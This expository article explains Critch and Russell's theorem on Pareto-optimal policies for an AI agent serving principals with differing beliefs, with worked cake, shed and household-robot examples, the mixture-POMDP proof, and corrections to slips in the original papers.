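# Pareto-Optimal Policies for Principals with Different Beliefs: Why Influence Shifts to the Better Predictor

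## Principals, policies and Harsanyi's fixed weights

People often share a single decision-maker. Shareholders share a company, governments share a treaty body, and a family may share a domestic robot. They have to agree beforehand on how it will act for each of them, and since the 1950s economists have had an answer for people who want different things but agree about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch (2017) considered the harder case in which they also disagree about what will happen. He proved that if no other agreement looked better to all of them at the outset, the shared agent must give more weight over time to the goals of whoever predicted its observations better.

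One of Critch's examples is a couple who buy a household robot. Suppose Alice wants it to spend the summer on the vegetable garden and Bob wants it to repair the roof. They also disagree about the weather. Alice puts the chance of a dry summer at 80%, and Bob puts it at 30%. The robot will see the weather as the summer goes on. What instructions should they give it in the spring?

### The terms

Alice and Bob are the robot's *principals*, the parties on whose behalf it acts. Each has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome, and wants its expected value (the average over outcomes, weighted by probability) to be as high as possible. Alice's might give 10 to a full harvest, 4 to a poor one and 0 to none, regardless of what happens to the roof. Each also has a *prior*, the probabilities he or she assigns to what will happen when the two choose the robot's instructions. Alice's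 prior includes an 80% chance of a dry summer. A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of observations and actions. The couple choose the policy in the spring. A simple one is "Water the beds after a dry week and work on the roof after a wet one."

To make this exact, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, write each principal's outlook as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model of acting over time when the state of the world is only partly seen. At each of n steps the world is in some state, the agent receives an observation whose odds depend on that state, and it acts; state and action together determine the odds of the next state. The robot may see a damp ceiling, for instance, without seeing the rotten beam above it. Alice's POMDP holds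 her probabilities for all of this along with her utility function, and Bob's holds his. The two must have the same possible actions, the same possible observations and the same number of steps, because one policy has to make sense in both. Everything else may differ. Principal j's probability for a whole course of events is then

P_j(s₁) × the product over all steps i of [ P_j(oᵢ | sᵢ) · π(aᵢ | hᵢ) · P_j(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

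where s, o and a stand for states, observations and actions, hᵢ is the history available to the agent at step i, and π is the policy. Only the π factor is common property. The other factors come from principal j's own view of the world, so Alice and Bob can read the same policy and expect quite different summers from it. The expected utility of the policy π for principal j, by that principal's own prior, is E_j[U_j; π].

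A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, with each judging by their own prior at the start. If the robot's instructions leave it idle on Sundays, and Alice and Bob would both rather it worked, those instructions are not Pareto optimal. As Critch points out, a policy that maximizes one principal's utility with no regard for the other is also Pareto optimal, so the condition does not guarantee fairness.

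### Harsanyi's theorem and the step that needs shared beliefs

The economists' answer comes from John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that a group and each of its members rank lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. Marcus Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives stronger conditions that restrict the signs of the weights. If the group also ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, no weight is negative. If, in addition, the group strictly prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member does and no member has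 the opposite preference, every weight is positive.

When the principals of a shared agent have the same prior, a Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The *initial weights* w₁ and w₂ are fixed at the start and determine how much each principal's expected utility counts. Their ratio sets the rate at which the robot should trade one principal's expected utility for the other's. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, the robot should give up one unit of Alice's expected utility whenever that gains Bob more than two, in both June and August. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights to choose. It is also fairly robust. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Leandro Nascimento, 2025) shows that if a group violates the Pareto conditions by at most a small margin, its utility function lies within half that margin of a weighted sum.

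In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Johan Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk (2025) give an argument for using a sum that also applies to the robot. Suppose Alice cares only about the harvest and Bob only about the roof. We can then compare two deals whose outcomes depend on a fair coin.

- Deal A: heads brings both the harvest and the roof, tails brings neither.
- Deal B: heads brings the harvest alone, tails brings the roof alone.

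Alice has an even chance of her harvest under either deal, and Bob has an even chance of his roof. Both are indifferent between the deals, so the group must be indifferent too. If we set the group's value for "neither" at zero, this indifference implies that the harvest and roof together are worth the sum of their separate values, so we don't need to assume that values add.

Now suppose Bob believes that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. He gets his roof on heads in deal A and on tails in deal B, so he prefers A. Alice gets her harvest on heads in both deals, so she is still indifferent. Because they are no longer both indifferent, the argument for adding their utilities fails. Its dependence on shared beliefs is easy to miss in Harsanyi's set-up, because the probabilities are part of each lottery's definition. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation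 of Beliefs and Tastes*, observe that the framework assumes people agree on those probabilities and differ only in their preferences.

The same dependence appears in the algebra of policies, where it is easier to locate. Critch and Russell first establish something that holds whatever the principals believe: a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes

w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π]

for some nonnegative weights. Their reason is geometric. The agent may choose at random between policies before it starts, so the pairs of expected utilities that Alice and Bob can reach form a convex region, one without dents, and every point on the outer edge of such a region maximizes some weighted sum. E₁ here is an average by Alice's prior and E₂ an average by Bob's.

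If E₁ and E₂ are the same average E, the sum w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π] simplifies to E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂; π]. The robot then has one goal and one set of beliefs, and after each observation it can keep acting as if it had a single owner. If the priors differ, the two terms can't be combined this way, because Alice's harvest is averaged over mostly dry summers and Bob's roof over mostly wet ones. Critch and Russell show that the agent must then also multiply each initial weight by the probability that principal gave to the observations so far. This shifts the relative weights, whereas under a shared prior the factors are equal and cancel.

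### Why talking might not settle it

Alice and Bob could talk about the weather. If talking always brought people to the same beliefs, fixed weights would be enough and Critch's problem would disappear. A famous theorem seems to imply that it does. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Robert Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, however different their private information. An event is *common knowledge* when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann's prior is earlier than the one defined above, because it is what a person believed before receiving any private information.

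Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each makes several tosses without knowing how many the other made, one exchange may not be enough for them to agree. His result implies that they will keep announcing and revising their estimates until they match.

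To prove this, let C be the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Whatever Alice has privately learned within C, her probability for the event is the same known number. Averaging over everything she might have learned shows that this number is also the event's probability given C. The same reasoning applies to Bob's number. Because they share a prior, the event has only one probability given C, so their numbers are equal.

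Both assumptions are needed. Without a common prior, the last step fails. Aumann also shows by example that it is not enough for each person to know the other's opinion. Suppose four cases a, b, c and d are equally likely, and two people estimate the probability that the true case is a or d. The first person learns only whether the true case is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and the second learns only whether it is d. If the true case is a, the first person's estimate is 1/2, the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's estimate. However, the second person cannot rule out c, and in case c the first would not know whether the second's estimate was 1/3 or 1. The second person therefore doesn't know that the first knows the second's estimate, and this is enough for the disagreement to persist.

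Harsanyi later argued that differences in people's probabilities should always come from differences in information, which amounts to assuming a common prior. Aumann was less sure, and noted that people who respect one another's opinions still disagree strongly, though he allowed that each might suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

Critch rejects both assumptions as descriptions of real people. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2020), he said that a person's prior is old, formed before much contact with others, and that people differ in genes, culture and education. Filan objected that people can revise even their basic way of forming beliefs by reasoning together. Critch agreed, but said that someone who does so has become a different Bayesian reasoner, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of updating. On common knowledge, he gave the example of two people who argue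 about whether the public needs privacy from AI systems and trace their dispute to a prediction about whether people will end up distressed. They go home satisfied that they have found the point they disagree on, but they may still mean different things by "distressed". In Critch's experience, a longer conversation always reveals a confusion like this.

His own theorem keeps one of these two assumptions, common knowledge. Critch and Russell assume that the principals' priors are common knowledge and that neither principal wants to revise their beliefs after learning the other's. They call this assumption critical, but add in a footnote that a persistent disagreement the agent cannot mediate would be enough. If Alice knows that Bob has read a long-range forecast she has not seen, the condition fails, because she has reason to move towards his estimate. By Aumann's theorem, consistent Bayesians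 can still disagree under this condition only if they started with different priors. Critch's doubts about a common prior therefore leave room for his result, but his doubts about common knowledge count against it as much as against Aumann's. His theorem describes an idealized state in which the principals have finished learning from each other's beliefs, which real principals may approach without reaching.

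### Origin and purpose

The mathematical ingredients were not new. *A fungibility theorem*, a forum post that grew out of discussions with Critch and Julia Galef, had used the convexity argument to justify weighing one person's several values against each other. According to an addendum, commenters noticed that which policies count as improvements depends on one's beliefs. The addendum left open whether to use past or present beliefs. Economists had also found very similar shifting weights in the theory of risk sharing.

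Critch's paper appeared in January 2017, when he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. The version with Russell followed in November and replaced the terms "players" and "machine" with "principals" and "agent". Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) presented the result at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, which added a working agent and a small experiment. One of the NeurIPS reviewers (2018) called the idea "conceptually genius" but thought it assumed a lot, because principals may be unwilling to reveal their beliefs or unable to state them precisely enough. Critch told Filan that the proof is easy and that the only special thing about it was "bothering to think about it".

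He was worried about a practical case, in which the two owners are nations deciding whether to deploy one very powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on its policy, each may build its own, and a race leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2017), the difference between a superintelligence aligned with one group's values and one aligned with another's is slight compared with the difference between either and a misaligned one. Each nation will compare the joint plan with its *outside option*, what it would get if it refused or left the agreement. Nobody drafting the plan knows exactly how good those options are, so a plan that could be better for one side without making the other worse off might needlessly fall short of that side's outside option. Making every such improvement raises the chance that both nations sign.

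This argument supports Pareto optimality as a way to reach agreement. Critch told Filan that he does not regard the rule as how things ought to be done. Principals with mistaken beliefs could gladly agree to it, each expecting to do well, and end up doing very badly.

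## A worked example: dividing a cake whose colour is disputed

A summer of gardening and roofing involves too many unknowns to calculate by hand, so Critch's numerical example is smaller. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake. Their robot will see the cake's colour and then give it all to Alice, give it all to Bob, or split it equally between them. Each of them gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Both have diminishing returns from cake, since the second half adds only 10.

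Neither Alice nor Bob cares what colour the cake is, but they disagree about what it will be. Alice thinks it is 90% likely to be red and 10% likely to be green, and Bob thinks the reverse. In Critch's first version, they disagree only about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors, whereas in Critch and Russell's version they disagree about the cake itself. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, because it depends only on the probability each principal gives to what the robot will observe.

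### The bet and the other eight policies

If the robot doesn't randomize, it has nine possible policies, since it can take any of three actions on seeing red and any of three on seeing green. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times her utility from the action it takes on seeing red, plus 0.1 times her utility from the action it takes on seeing green. Bob's is calculated the same way, but with 0.1 for red and 0.9 for green.

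| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| split | split | 20 | 20 |
| all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| all to Alice | split | 29 | 18 |
| split | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| split | all to Alice | 21 | 2 |
| all to Bob | split | 2 | 21 |
| all to Bob | all to Alice | 3 | 3 |

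The first policy is in effect a bet on the colour. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from it, so both prefer it to always splitting.

It is also Pareto optimal. The two principals' expectations add up to 54, and any policy that was better for one principal and no worse for the other would have a higher total. No other policy in the table has a total above 47. Randomizing between policies can't raise the total above 54, because it only averages their totals.

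A robot serving only Alice or only Bob would ignore the colour. The colour matters only because the robot serves both and they disagree about it. Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The person holding the stakes needs to know the answer, even though it may not affect anyone's plans.

Alice's 27 and Bob's 27 add up to 54, more than the 40 units of utility that one cake can produce between two people, because they are calculated from different priors. Whether such a gain is a real improvement is disputed. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that Pareto improvements are less compelling when beliefs differ.

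### Why no fixed weight produces the bet

Now suppose that the robot follows Harsanyi's formula in the most obvious way. It looks at the cake, works out what each principal can expect from each action given the colour, and maximizes r times Alice's expected utility plus 1 − r times Bob's. The number r lies between 0 and 1 and never changes. Once the robot has seen the colour, the result of each action is certain, so the three scores are:

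- all to Alice: 30r
- split: 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20
- all to Bob: 30(1 − r)

These scores are the same whether the cake is red or green. Critch and Russell show that no value of r gives both principals the 27 that each expects from the bet.

- **r below 1/3.** Giving everything to Bob scores more than 20, so he gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Alice expects 0.
- **r equal to 1/3.** Splitting and giving everything to Bob both score 20, while giving everything to Alice scores 10. The robot may choose either of the tied actions or randomize between them. Alice never gets more than half, so the most she can expect is 20, which she gets if the robot always splits.
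- **r between 1/3 and 2/3.** Splitting has the highest score. Both expect 20.
- **r equal to 2/3 or above it.** These cases mirror the first two, with Alice and Bob exchanged. Bob expects at most 20 when r is 2/3, and nothing when r is higher.

The ties need separate treatment because the robot could use the colour to break them. At r = 1/3, for instance, it could split a red cake and give Bob all of a green one. Alice would then expect 18 and Bob 29. This is Pareto-optimal, but Alice expects 9 less than she would from the bet.

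Both versions of the paper contain a slip here. A parenthesis puts Alice's maximum of 20 at the point where the robot is certain to give Bob the whole cake, whatever its colour. Alice would get nothing in that case, so that probability should be 0 instead of 1. The proof still holds because it requires only that she cannot expect more than 20.

A fixed r can therefore produce some Pareto-optimal policies, such as giving Bob everything. But every r strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, including the even-handed choice of 1/2, makes the robot split the cake, even though both principals would prefer the bet.

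### Why averaging the beliefs fails too

Alice and Bob might instead settle their disagreement before they instruct the robot. They could average their priors, which makes red and green equally likely, and tell the robot to maximize the expected sum of their utilities. The sum is 40 if the robot splits the cake and 30 if it doesn't, so it always splits. The bet is worth only 15 to each under the averaged prior.

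A different average would not help. Franz Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) shows that, for groups that maximize expected utility and revise their preferences by Bayesian updating, the only continuous rules that meet a minimal Pareto requirement combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically. With equal weights, the geometric average of 90% and 10% is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for each colour. This becomes 50% after rescaling, so the robot splits the cake again. It would do so under any single prior, because 40 exceeds 30 whichever colour the cake is.

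Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) prove a general result behind this failure in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*. Suppose a group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. If the group must adopt any belief that all its members share, and its choices must be Pareto optimal in every case, then its beliefs must be dictatorial, meaning that they always follow one particular member's. With the cake, following one principal's beliefs is not enough if the robot still adds the utilities. If it adopts Alice's 90% for red, it still splits the cake, because splitting gives the higher total utility whichever colour the cake is, but both principals still prefer the bet by their own priors.

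The bet is attractive because Alice and Bob each average their utility using their own probabilities. Any method that first merges their beliefs and then applies the result to both utilities loses this link between each person's utility and their own beliefs.

### Which weights stay fixed and which move

The earlier convexity argument shows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ for some fixed initial weights. This is consistent with the failure of the rule that uses r, because the initial weights apply to what each principal expects before anyone has seen the cake, while r applies to what each can expect once the colour is known.

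We can see the connection by giving Alice and Bob initial weights of 1/2 each and writing out the sum. Let A be Alice's utility and B be Bob's, with the colour as a subscript:

½E₁ + ½E₂ = (0.45 A_red + 0.05 B_red) + (0.05 A_green + 0.45 B_green)

The robot's choice for a red cake affects only the first bracket, where giving everything to Alice scores 13.5, splitting scores 10, and giving everything to Bob scores 1.5. Alice therefore gets the red cake, and by the same calculation Bob gets the green one, so maximizing a sum with fixed initial weights produces the bet.

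Within the first bracket, though, Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's, because each initial weight has been multiplied by the probability that principal gave to red. Rescaling 0.45 and 0.05 to sum to one gives 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, which are their *current weights* after the robot has seen red. After green, the weights are 0.1 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob. A robot that keeps its initial equal weights after seeing the colour leaves out this multiplication, so it splits the cake.

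Desai and colleagues point out that a policy that favours Alice after one observation and Bob after another can appeal to both in advance, because each thinks the observation that favours them is the likely one.

The bet can be the best policy even when the initial weights are unequal. The robot gives Alice all of a red cake whenever her current weight exceeds 2/3, the same threshold as in the proof. Suppose her initial weight is 0.2 and Bob's is 0.8. If the cake is red, each weight is multiplied by the probability that person gave to red, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for Alice and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for Bob. Alice's current weight is then about 0.69, so she still gets the whole cake. The bet remains the best policy as long as her initial weight is between 2/11 and 9/11. Just below 2/11 the robot would split a red cake, and just above 9/11 it would split a green one.

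### When the disagreement is smaller

When each side is 90% confident, the disagreement is extreme. Suppose instead that Alice assigns probability p to red, Bob assigns the same probability to green, and their initial weights are equal. Each then expects 30p from the bet and 20 from splitting, so the bet is better only if p is greater than 2/3. At 60%, the bet is worth 18 to each of them, so both prefer to split. The robot's current weights still move to 0.6 and 0.4 when it sees the colour, but neither exceeds 2/3, so it splits the cake.

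Diminishing returns cause this. If half a cake were worth half as much as a whole one (15 instead of 20), the bet would be better at any confidence above 50%. If half a cake were worth 28, the bet would be worse even at 90%, since each principal would be risking a nearly perfect outcome for a small gain. The more the first half matters compared with the second, the more confident both principals must be before they will risk losing it.

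A small disagreement can still matter if the initial weights are unequal. Let p be 60% again, but let Alice's initial weight be 0.6. If Alice and Bob had the same prior, the robot would always split the cake, because 0.6 is below 2/3. With their actual beliefs, Alice's weight rises to about 0.69 after red and falls to 0.5 after green. The best policy therefore gives her the whole cake if it is red and splits it if it is green. Alice expects 26 and Bob expects 12. At 60% confidence, the robot ignores the colour only if Alice's initial weight is between 3/7 and 4/7, or if the initial weights are so unequal that one person gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

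The example also depends on the robot being able to cut the cake only in half. *Sharing Beliefs* (Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues, 1999) considers an exchange economy in which total resources are the same whatever happens, much as there is one cake whatever its colour. It shows that Pareto-optimal allocations give each person full insurance, meaning the same amount in every case, if and only if everyone has the same prior. Any difference in priors therefore makes it optimal for someone's share to depend on what happens.

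Suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere, and a share x is worth 50x − 20x² to whoever gets it. This formula keeps the earlier values of 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for the whole cake, with a smooth curve between them. If the principals start with equal weights and each has confidence p in their own prediction, the best policy gives whoever predicted the colour correctly a share of 1.5p − 0.25, up to the whole cake. At 51% confidence, that share is 51.5%. At 60%, it is 65%, and each principal expects a value of 20.45, slightly more than the 20 from an even split. At 90%, the correct predictor gets the whole cake, as in Critch's original example.

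## The theorem and its proof

The cake robot acts once, after one observation. Critch's theorem covers robots that observe and act many times, and it gives a rule for each of their choices. Suppose the robot has reached some history h, which consists of its observations so far and its own earlier actions. It now has to pick an action, or odds over actions, which we can call α. Under a Pareto-optimal policy it picks the α that maximizes

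w₁ · P₁(observations | do(actions)) · E₁[U₁ | h, α] + w₂ · P₂(observations | do(actions)) · E₂[U₂ | h, α]

The initial weights are w₁ and w₂. P_j(observations | do(actions)) is principal j's prior probability for the robot's observations so far, taking the robot's earlier actions as given. E_j[U_j | h, α] is the utility principal j would expect, after updating their own beliefs on h, if the robot did α now and followed its policy from then on. The rule has a few exceptions, which are easier to see after the proof.

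### Two models and one policy

Alice's and Bob's POMDPs need to share only their actions, observations and number of steps. Their states may differ, so Alice's model may include a rotten beam that Bob's doesn't. Each utility function depends on the whole sequence of states, so Alice may care whether the tomatoes wilted in July as well as how many she picks in September. The policy may use all past observations and actions, an assumption that Critch and Russell call full memory.

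The proof uses the earlier formula for the probability a principal assigns to a whole course of events. The formula multiplies the principal's part, which doesn't depend on the policy, by the policy's part, which is the same for Alice and Bob. A reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues noticed that this product runs one step too far and ends with a state the robot never observes. The error doesn't affect the proof, because the utility functions stop at the state before.

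*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that memory matters here, with an example that we can adapt to Alice and Bob. They both want the robot to open a locked shed. The robot has a brass key, a steel key and two attempts. Alice is certain that the brass key fits and the steel one doesn't, and Bob is certain of the reverse. The outcome is worth 4 to each of them if the first attempt succeeds, 2 if the second does, and nothing if neither does.

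| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| brass both times | 4 | 0 |
| brass, then steel if brass fails | 4 | 2 |
| steel, then brass if steel fails | 2 | 4 |
| steel both times | 0 | 4 |

A robot with no memory could pick a key at random on each attempt, which is worth 2.5 to each principal. A robot that remembers could pick the first key at random and switch if that key fails, which is worth 3 to each. If Alice and Bob were both certain of the same key, memory would not help the robot.

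### Why a weighted sum appears

We can plot every policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before it starts, follows one policy on heads and another on tails, and never switches. Alice and Bob agree on the coin's odds even if they disagree about the shed, so each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two policies, weighted by those odds. The new point therefore lies on the line segment between the original two. The robot can reach every point on that segment by changing the odds, so the region of achievable points is convex.

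The region is also a polygon. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are finitely many policies that never randomize, and every other policy is equivalent to a lottery over these. Each corner of the region therefore comes from a policy that never randomizes. In the shed problem, the corners are the four points in the table.

Every point above and to the right of a Pareto-optimal point would be better for both principals, so none of them is achievable. These better points form a convex region, as the achievable points do, and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. This line passes through the Pareto-optimal point. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the better points, so its equation can be written as w₁x + w₂y = constant, with neither weight below zero. The achievable region lies on the lower side of the line, so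 no achievable point has a higher value of w₁x + w₂y than the Pareto-optimal point. For the bet on the cake, the line is x + y = 54.

Critch and Russell assume that the robot can toss a coin at the start. Grand-Clément proves that a robot with memory doesn't need one, because it can get the same results by randomizing as it goes. Suppose the coin would choose between "brass both times" and "steel both times". The robot can pick its first key at random and then use the same key again, and each principal expects 2 either way. In general, the robot calculates at each history how likely each of the two policies was to have produced its past actions, and it mixes their next actions in that proportion. This calculation uses only the policy's part of the product above, so the same step-by-step policy reproduces the coin toss in both Alice's model and Bob's, even though the models differ.

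### The mixture problem

The sum w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π] contains averages under two different priors, so it doesn't yet look like the goal of a single decision-maker. Critch turns it into one by imagining a coin toss that happens before the robot starts and that the robot never sees. With probability w₁ the coin lands on side 1, and the world then follows Alice's model and the final score comes from her utility function. With probability w₂ it lands on side 2, and Bob's model and utility function apply instead. This is the *mixture problem*.

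Formally, a state of the mixture problem is a pair (j, s), where j is the side of the coin and s is a state from principal j's model. The value of j never changes. The robot's expected utility in the mixture problem is

P(coin = 1) · E₁[U₁; π] + P(coin = 2) · E₂[U₂; π] = w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π]

This is the weighted sum from the previous step. A policy maximizes that sum if and only if it is optimal for the mixture problem, which is an ordinary POMDP with one utility function and one set of probabilities. We can therefore apply what is known about single POMDPs to an agent with two principals.

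Neither principal believes in the coin, since Alice thinks her model is right and Bob thinks his is. The coin is only there to make the algebra work, though a later section discusses whether it can be read as uncertainty about what is valuable. Desai and colleagues describe the construction as a generalization of one from Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which an agent that doesn't know how its world works treats the correct model as a hidden part of the state. In their version, the hidden part also determines the utility function. One of their reviewers objected to the name "reinforcement learning" because the robot knows both models from the start and calculates its policy from them, without trial and error.

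Critch and Russell's formal definition of the mixture problem contains an error. It gives the probability of an observation o in state (j, s) as P(coin = j) · P_j(o | s), when it should be P_j(o | s) alone. The distribution of the first state already includes the coin's odds, and the extra factor would count them again at every observation. The error cancels if the initial weights are equal, but otherwise it can change what the robot does. In the cake example with initial weights of 0.2 and 0.8, Alice gets all of a red cake. The extra factor would change the products from 0.18 and 0.08 to 0.036 and 0.064, so Alice's current weight would be 0.36 and the robot would split the cake. The proof itself uses the correct probabilities, and Desai and colleagues define the mixture without the extra factor.

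### From one sum to a rule for every history

An optimal policy for the mixture problem is a plan that covers every possible history. To find what it does at a particular history, Critch uses Richard Bellman's 1957 principle that we can build an optimal plan backwards. We first choose the best last action for every history that might precede it, then the best second-to-last action given those choices, and so on to the beginning. At each history, the robot has to consider only the futures that can still follow from it.

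Textbooks usually present this method for rewards that add up over time, but Critch and Russell note that their version puts no condition on the utility function. The robot remembers its whole history, so it can account for past events that still affect the final score, such as tomatoes that wilted in July.

At history h, then, the robot picks the α with the highest expected utility in the mixture problem. It doesn't know how the coin landed, so this expectation has two parts:

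P(coin = 1 | h) · E₁[U₁ | h, α] + P(coin = 2 | h) · E₂[U₂ | h, α]

The robot's observations are evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule,

P(coin = j | h) = w_j · P_j(observations | do(actions)) / D

where D is the sum of w₁ · P₁(observations | do(actions)) and w₂ · P₂(observations | do(actions)). These probabilities are the current weights. D is the same for both principals and for every α, so dividing by it never affects which α is best. If we leave it out, we get the rule at the start of this section, which completes the proof.

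For example, suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5. Alice gave a dry first week a probability of 80%, Bob gave it 30%, and the week turns out dry. The robot must now either water the beds or work on the roof. Alice expects a utility of 9 if it waters and 5 if it works on the roof. Bob expects 2 if it waters and 8 if it works on the roof. Under the initial weights, watering would score 5.5 and roofing 6.5, so the robot would work on the roof. The rule multiplies the weights by 0.8 and 0.3, which gives 0.4 for Alice and 0.15 for Bob. Watering then scores 0.4 × 9 + 0.15 × 2 = 3.9 and roofing scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.15 × 8 = 3.2, so the robot waters the beds.

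Bob's 8 is his own estimate. He has updated on the dry week but still expects more rain than Alice does. She may think the roof will hardly matter this summer, but the robot doesn't use her forecast to decide how much the repair would help him. However badly Bob predicts, even after ten dry weeks that he thought unlikely, the robot still uses his model to judge what is good for him, and his poor record only lowers his weight. The robot does this even though it could work out from the same record that Alice's model predicts better, because the couple chose the policy in the spring, when Bob judged every possible plan for his roof by his own model.

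The rule also changes the weights, but only in response to differences in what the principals predicted the robot would observe, so the weights can stay fixed even when the principals disagree. Suppose Alice thinks that a noise in the attic comes from mice and Bob thinks that it comes from the wind, but they give the same probability to every sound the robot might hear. Their weights never change, though the robot must still judge Alice's interests by a model with mice in it and Bob's by a model without them.

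### Why predicting the robot earns no credit

The "do" in the rule is notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It marks an action as something that someone sets from outside, so that the action tells us nothing about what came before it. For the robot's history, Critch and Russell define the probability as

P_j(observations | do(actions)) = the sum over all sequences of states of P_j(s₁) × the product over steps of [ P_j(oᵢ | sᵢ) · P_j(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

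This is the principal's part of the earlier product, with the policy's part left out. The actions still appear because they affect what happens next. Alice gets credit for correctly predicting that the soil would be damp after the robot watered the beds, but nobody gets credit for predicting that the robot would water them. Alice and Bob both know the policy, so they agree on the probability of each of its choices at any given history, and these probabilities cancel when we compare the two principals.

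Ordinary conditional probability would give the wrong answer. Suppose the robot follows the policy "Water the beds after a dry week and work on the roof after a wet one" and waters the beds in the second week. Both principals can then infer that the first week was dry, so each would put the probability of a dry first week *given that the robot watered* at 100%, and Alice's better forecast would gain her no influence. If the action is instead set from outside, the probabilities are still 80% and 30%. Desai and colleagues write the same term as a plain conditional probability, without the "do", but their theorem is correct only if we read that term in Pearl's sense.

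Ordinary conditioning also breaks down for actions the policy never takes. The probability of an observation given that the robot painted the fence is undefined if the robot was certain not to paint it, yet Bellman's method has to compare such actions with the ones the robot takes. With "do", each principal's model supplies a probability for what would follow from any action.

### Shared priors and larger groups

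If the two POMDPs differ only in their utility functions, the probability factors cancel and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum, which Critch and Russell derive as a corollary. In that sum, fixed weights require only that the principals agree about observations, as with the noise in the attic, but merging the two utility functions into one also requires them to agree about the hidden states.

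With n principals, the rule becomes a sum with one term for each principal, and the initial weights again add to one. The achievable points form a solid in n dimensions, a flat surface replaces the separating line, and the hidden coin becomes a die with n sides. Critch and Russell say the proof is essentially the same. Desai and colleagues point out that one can also add the principals one at a time, in any order. With initial weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, we can mix the first two POMDPs in the proportion 5/8 to 3/8, and then mix the result with the third in the proportion 0.8 to 0.2.

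### Where "if and only if" needs care

In every version of the theorem, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it follows the rule for some non-negative initial weights. Whether this is true depends on the definition of Pareto optimality, which changed between versions. In the January 2017 version, a policy was Pareto optimal if no other policy was better for *both* principals, which is now called weak Pareto optimality. In November 2017, Critch and Russell used the stronger definition given earlier, under which no other policy may be better for one principal without being worse for the other. Desai and colleagues returned to the weak definition in 2018.

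The shed example shows the difference between weak and strong Pareto optimality. If Alice's initial weight is 0 and Bob's is 1, the weighted sum is Bob's expected utility. Two policies in the table maximize it by giving him 4. "Steel, then brass" is also worth 2 to Alice, while "steel both times" is worth nothing to her. "Steel both times" is weakly Pareto optimal, because no policy gives Bob more than 4. It isn't strongly Pareto optimal, because the robot could help Alice without making Bob worse off by trying the brass key second. So a policy that maximizes one principal's expected utility and ignores the other's is guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal, but not strongly.

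Grand-Clément explains that maximizing a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities with nonnegative weights guarantees weak Pareto optimality. If the achievable region is convex, every weakly Pareto-optimal policy maximizes such a sum. Positive weights guarantee strong Pareto optimality, since any gain for one principal without a loss for the other would raise the sum.

If the region has finitely many corners, every strongly Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum whose weights are all above zero. This is a classical result in linear programming, and *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) proves it again for use in games. In the shed problem, a horizontal line touches the region at the corner (2, 4), which corresponds to a weight of zero for Alice. If we tilt the line slightly, it still touches the region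 only at that corner, so any weight for Alice between 0 and 1/2 also works.

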